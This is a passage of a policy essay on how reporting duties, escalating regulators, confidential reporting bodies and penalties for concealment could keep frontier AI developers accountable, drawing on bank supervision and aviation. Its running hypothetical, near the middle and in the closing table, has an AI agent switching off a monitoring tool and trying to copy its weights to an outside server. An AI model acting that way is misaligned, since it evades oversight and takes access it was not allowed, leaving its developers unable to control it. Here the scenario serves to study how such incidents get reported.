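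Both would replace several forums with fewer but potentially stronger ones. Auditors who visited twice a year could learn far more than a state office that receives a short form, and the power to block a model would go beyond anything in the state laws. But the country would depend heavily on one government. After the attack on Hugging Face, Cal OES concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report, yet the attorneys general of Alabama and California still issued subpoenas. If a single federal agency had reached the same conclusion, official questioning might have stopped. The effect would also depend on whether the override covered general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, which California is using against OpenAI.

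SB 53 already contains a way to reduce duplicate reporting while keeping the state involved. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, provided its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California will treat the developer as complying with the state's reporting duty for as long as it does so. Breaking the federal rule would also violate SB 53. If the federal rule became too weak, Cal OES would have to withdraw the designation.

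This clause would save a developer a report, but it covers only incidents, so the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports. The clause would also apply even if the federal rule didn't require developers to send California a copy. The state could then still penalise a developer for failing to report an incident, but might not hear about the incident in time to ask its own questions. A better federal rule would require developers to send the same report to every government entitled to see it.

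### Many reports and few questions

Bovens and colleagues place overload and deficit at opposite ends of a continuum, with most public bodies somewhere in between. This treats accountability as a single quantity, but reporting and questioning can vary separately, as in Brandsma and Schillemans's cube, so a company can have too much of one and too little of the other. Percy and d'Avila Garcez quote a warning from an earlier version of their framework, published in 2021, that immature AI regulation would be "either ineffective or overwhelming". It could be both if, for example, a company filed 40 documents a year with six governments and none of them asked why a test was missing.

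The evidence for overload among frontier developers is weak so far. Reporting will certainly take more work from January, but the largest companies can handle it, and the frontier AI laws mostly repeat each other's requirements without contradicting them. There is more reason to worry about developers learning to look good to forums, because most of the officials who receive their reports can't check them against anything else. OpenAI's missing tiers are a warning sign of this but don't yet prove it.

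Insufficient questioning is better documented. OpenAI has faced an unusual number of forums since July, but the public still does not know why its staff kept testing after the early warnings.

A company might even prefer to have many weak forums. Schillemans and Bovens quote the political scientist Robert Keohane, who observed that in a democratic era it is hard to dismiss demands for accountability openly, and that it may be cleverer to answer to more and more people until accountability erodes. A developer could do this by appointing an advisory panel, inviting several evaluators with narrow assignments, and referring each forum's difficult questions to another. It could then point to a long list of bodies that oversee it. The number of follow-up questions it could not avoid would measure its accountability better than the length of that list.

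## How can duties to report and penalties be combined?

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds in old test logs that, three weeks earlier, an AI agent switched off a monitoring tool and tried to copy its model's weights to a server outside the company. The transfer failed only because the server happened to be offline. The attempt did no harm, and no outsider knows about it. But the engineer's team had skipped a security check that would have revealed the weakness the agent used.

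Other developers and a regulator could learn a lot from this near miss, but the company itself might learn the wrong lesson. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes research on how near misses "may masquerade as success", because airlines can take an averted collision as proof that their safety systems work.

The engineer has good reasons to keep quiet. A report would get the team into trouble, and a company that passed it on would be giving evidence to officials who could punish it. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes the same reluctance in aviation, where many people hesitated to report their own mistakes to an authority that could discipline them. But abolishing penalties wouldn't solve the problem, because the company could then give a vague answer, or none at all, without being punished.

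### Starting with a conversation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators combine persuasion and punishment in sequence. Companies that want to comply resent being treated as criminals and stop volunteering information, while companies that don't want to comply take advantage of a regulator that only talks. The regulator often can't tell which kind it is dealing with, so it should start by talking to the company and choose its next step based on the response. If persuasion fails, it can send a warning, then impose a fine or an order, and finally suspend or withdraw the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator should ease off.

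This partly answers Mansbridge's worry that threats spoil good motives, since a company that acts in good faith would mostly face conversation. But the conversation depends on the possibility of penalties. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a warning has little force if its recipients know that an order will never follow.

Bank supervision is the usual example. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) reads large banks' board papers and internal audit reports, meets their executives and inspects their offices. Each year it sends every large bank a letter that assesses its condition and lists what it must improve. If a bank doesn't respond, FINMA can raise its capital requirements, restrict its business and ultimately take away its licence.

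### Why did escalation fail at Credit Suisse?

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two large global banks, was close to insolvency in March 2023 after years of scandals and losses, and UBS took it over in an emergency deal. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, reports that since 2012 it had opened 43 preliminary investigations of the bank, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against it. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points for the bank to act on, 113 of which it classed as high-risk or critical. FINMA says these figures show that it "exhausted its options and legal powers".

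The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) is more critical of FINMA. It agrees that FINMA made ample use of letters, inspections and stress tests, but finds that Credit Suisse made little progress. FINMA had to repeat some requests over several years, yet it "very rarely issued formal rulings", which would have been easier to enforce. The committee's account is more convincing on this point because FINMA's figures mostly measure its activity, and a supervisor can record hundreds of problems because the bank expects nothing worse than another letter.

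FINMA also relaxed one requirement. In 2017 it granted the bank's parent company a "regulatory filter", which stopped a coming change in accounting rules from affecting the parent's reported capital. FINMA expected the filter to be worth about 8 billion Swiss francs, but it was worth 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it at the end of 2019. Without it, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The committee considered the filter lawful but inappropriate, because it obscured the bank's condition and meant that FINMA did not have to order the bank to raise capital earlier.

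Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise that FINMA never used its strongest power. The obvious reason is that withdrawing the licence of such a large bank could have caused the crisis FINMA wanted to prevent. By March 2023 FINMA had prepared to restructure the bank, but the authorities judged that the UBS takeover would be faster and less risky.

FINMA imposed extra capital requirements and restricted some of the bank's business. But in *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA complains that it could not fine the bank or routinely publish its enforcement proceedings, and that Swiss law did not require banks to assign responsibilities clearly to named senior managers. FINMA (2024) adds that it lacked the power to intervene early, unlike its foreign counterparts. If a regulator has too few options between mild measures and a catastrophic one, a company can reasonably bet that the regulator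 won't use the catastrophic one.

Fines alone would probably not have reformed Credit Suisse. According to the committee, the bank paid more than 11 billion francs in fines, settlements and damages between 2012 and 2022. It also paid 31.7 billion in bonuses and other variable pay over the same period, so the people who took the risks were well paid even as the bank lost money. This supports making named managers responsible more than it supports larger fines.

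The inquiry blamed the bank's management for the crisis and found no misconduct by officials that had caused it (Swiss Parliament, 2024). But it also described growing political pressure on FINMA, and a reluctance after 2015 to regulate Swiss banks more strictly than other countries regulated theirs. An AI regulator could expect to hear the same argument, that stricter rules would make domestic companies less competitive.

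Switzerland still hasn't changed the law. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) proposes fines, earlier intervention, routine publication of completed proceedings, and a document in each larger bank that sets out which senior manager is responsible for which decisions. The consultation closed on 19 November. finews.ch's *Finanzmarktaufsicht* (2026) reports that the banks owned by Swiss cantons, which usually stay out of regulatory disputes, have warned that FINMA would become a "Megabehörde" (mega-authority), though FINMA disagrees.

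A regulator of frontier AI would likewise need measures between a warning letter and the withdrawal of a widely used model, such as suspending one kind of internal test, cutting experimental agents off from the internet or sending in an inspector.

### Letting a different body collect the reports

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control, and their jet crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, as Connell recounts in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2017), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain.

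The FAA started a national programme for reporting such incidents in 1975 and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who used it. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the programme failed because most aviation organisations opposed it. Their opposition stemmed partly from an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose contributors believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA then asked NASA, which does not police pilots, to receive the reports as an "honest broker".

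The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the system works now:

1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that identifies the sender.
2. NASA looks for crimes and accidents, and passes any such reports to the authorities with the names still on them.
3. For all other reports, NASA contacts the sender if it needs more detail, returns the strip as a receipt and deletes anything that could identify the people involved.
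4. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and publishes findings from the reports it has collected.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports, and it may not use them to punish anyone unless they concern a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake from another source, it can record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the pilot was unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. And the pilot must prove, with the returned strip, that the report went to NASA within ten days. Pilots therefore have a reason to report promptly, since they lose this protection if they don't.

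The strongest objection came from the FAA. At first, one timely report protected everybody involved in an incident, including people who had reported nothing. In 1979 the agency's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish this "blanket immunity" because the FAA believed it could not enforce its rules properly with it in place. Pilots' groups protested, and Bond accepted a compromise. Under the current rules, only people who report get the waiver, which answers much of the objection.

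*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes how reports to the system rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, and AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, counted 94,302 in 2017. About 42% of reports involve no broken rules, so immunity cannot be the only reason people send them.

It is harder to say how much safer the system has made flying. Eisenbraun describes specific improvements, such as a new surface for a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet. But in a 1979 evaluation, aviation groups mostly said the programme had produced safety benefits, while the FAA mostly said it had not. Some separate evidence suggests that supervision can hinder learning. In flight simulator experiments, novice pilots who had to answer to supervisors were less likely, after a close call, to think about how they could have reduced the danger.

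An independent body could collect reports from AI companies' staff in the same way, but with so few frontier developers it would struggle to keep the reports anonymous. The body could wait until it had similar reports from several companies, though this would delay any warning. Reporting could also begin inside the companies. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes programmes that individual airlines run under agreements with the pilots' union and the FAA, in which pilots who report mistakes to their employer get limited immunity.

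The protection should cover the engineer more readily than the company. A pilot's small mistake can be a momentary lapse, but an AI company that repeatedly skips security checks to save time has made a business decision. If one employee's report gave the company immunity, the company could keep skipping them without penalty.

### Making concealment cost more than the error

Another approach is to keep the penalty for the error but charge much more for hiding it. Suppose a company owes a fine *F* for an error that it reports. If it hides the error, there is a probability *d* that the truth comes out, and it then owes *F* plus an extra fine *H*. Reporting is cheaper on average if

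*H* > *F* × (1 − *d*) / *d*

If the fine is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under the state laws, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the extra fine for hiding an error has to exceed $9 million. The regulator could also reduce the fine for errors that companies report promptly. If it forgave 90% of the $1 million, reporting and hiding would cost the same on average without an extra fine, so a small one would make reporting cheaper.

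Bad publicity changes the calculation much more. Suppose news of the near miss would cost the company $200 million in lost business, whoever disclosed it. The extra fine would then have to exceed about $1.8 billion. But if the regulator kept the company's report confidential, reporting would cost only the $1 million fine, while hiding the near miss would cost an average of $20.1 million even without an extra fine. Confidentiality can therefore encourage reporting more than a very large penalty can, though the public learns less.

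Heavy penalties for concealment can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because it can't be punished for hiding a problem it never found. SB 53's deadline runs only from discovery, but the FAA's ten days run from the date when the person became aware of the violation or "should have been aware" of it, which gives people a reason to check. Under a rule like the FAA's, the engineer's company would have to explain why nobody had read the logs for three weeks.

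Concealment can be hard to distinguish from slowness. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel, write that OpenAI's engineers did not understand the wider significance of May's warnings until an audit in July. That may be what happened, but a company that had hidden a problem could give a similar account. A law could partly address this by requiring companies to report strange behaviour before they can explain it, and by reserving the largest fines for deleted records, false statements and orders to keep quiet.

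A large fine can also give a company a reason to continue an old cover-up. If a new manager discovers that a predecessor hid an incident, telling the regulator could cost the company millions. The regulator could reduce the penalty for companies that correct the record before anyone else exposes the cover-up.

The Credit Suisse case shows that a rule against concealment doesn't guarantee compliance. The Swiss regulator FINMA reprimanded the bank several times between 2014 and 2019 for giving it inadequate information, and filed criminal charges over possibly false information, but still had to keep asking for better reporting.

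### Publish, sign a contract, then pass a law

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a sequence of stages that frontier developers could begin without waiting for a government. In the first, each company would publish a summary of every important decision, about tests as well as releases. The full record would include who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The summary would name the person who made the decision but not the people who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely.

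The company would also publish how long it took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. If the gap between these times widens, unresolved problems may be passing from one model to the next, though Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat fast building as proof of danger. The company would state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

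The second stage is a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop specific actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of capability or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. This goes beyond what evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic can do today. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could stop training and releases only once an agreed number of companies had signed, because a company that accepted this power alone could fall behind. In the third stage, a law would add licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

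The main weakness is that a company could leave the contract when supervision mattered most. If the supervisor stopped a model that had taken years of work, the company might withdraw, restructure itself or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit this, but reply that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business, and that a contract would build expertise while legislators wrote the law. They compare the arrangement to the New York banks' clearing house, which, before the United States had a central bank, examined its members and expelled those that failed.

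The comparison is helpful, but it somewhat overstates what an AI company would lose by leaving a supervision contract. A bank that lost its place in the clearing house lost something it needed to do business. An AI company would lose comparable support only if its investors and customers followed through, and many of them want the next model as soon as possible. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the first stage.

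Publishing names could also lead people to protect themselves rather than make the best decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that someone with too much to lose may choose the option that is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon refuses very sick patients to keep the death rate down. They propose reviewing whether the person disclosed the evidence and responded to warnings, rather than how the decision turned out. They accept that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

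### Should secretive developers have to prove their innocence?

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) proposes giving developers a choice. A company could register with a public authority how it trains and runs its models, and the authority would assess both against a recognised standard. If the company preferred to keep this information private, it would be legally accountable for every reported effect of its model and would have to prove that the model did not cause a reported harm.

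The proposal puts the burden on the party with the evidence. A person who suspects that an AI agent broke into a company's network cannot search the developer's logs, but the developer can. A developer that kept good records could show that none of its agents had contacted the network, and keeping its records secret would no longer help it in court.

But even an honest developer often can't prove that its system didn't cause a harm. If someone says that a chatbot's advice led to a bad investment, the developer may be able to show what the chatbot wrote but not what the investor would otherwise have done. Liability for "every effect" would also invite many weak or invented claims, which large companies could afford to fight more easily than small ones. Singhal accepts that the choice would slow development but argues that it would stop people from coming to accept deaths and other harm as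 ordinary AI accidents. This is a reason for some liability, but it doesn't solve the problem of proof.

A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The injured person would first have to produce some evidence that the model was involved, and the burden would shift only if the developer refused to hand over relevant records or had failed to keep them. Similarly, under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

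### One near miss under each design

The engineer who found the failed transfer reports it through the company's internal channel. The table assumes that the escalating regulator and the rule on concealment both cover near misses, although California's law mostly does not cover them.

| Design | What follows the internal report | If managers sit on it |
|---|---|---|
| California's present law | The company investigates, but probably has no duty to tell Cal OES | The engineer may be able to go to the attorney general as a protected whistleblower |
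| Escalating regulator | The company tells the regulator, and they agree on a date for fixing the test environment | The regulator inspects, bans similar tests until the company fixes the problem, then seeks a fine |
| Separate reporting body | The engineer also tells the body, which removes the names and warns other developers | The warning still goes out, but the regulator doesn't learn which company to question |
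| Heavier penalty for concealment | The company tells the regulator and pays little for the skipped check | The company owes far more if the near miss comes out |
| *Who Can Say No?*, with a contract | The supervisor reads who approved the test without the check, and whether anyone objected | The supervisor goes to an executive, the board and the independent body, and can stop agents from working outside the test environment |
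| Burden of proof | Nothing, because nobody has reported any harm | If the agent tries again and a stolen copy is later used in a cyberattack, a closed developer may have to prove that the copy wasn't its model |

A legislature could adopt several of these at once, but it would have to make them work together. A confidential reporting body does not make the company more likely to get caught, because it never tells the regulator whose near miss it was, so the engineer would also need a protected way to report to the regulator. If that route raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%, the extra fine needed to make reporting worthwhile for the company would fall from $9 million to $1.5 million. An engineer who mainly wanted other developers to fix the same weakness could use the confidential body, and one who thought managers were hiding the near miss could go to the regulator.
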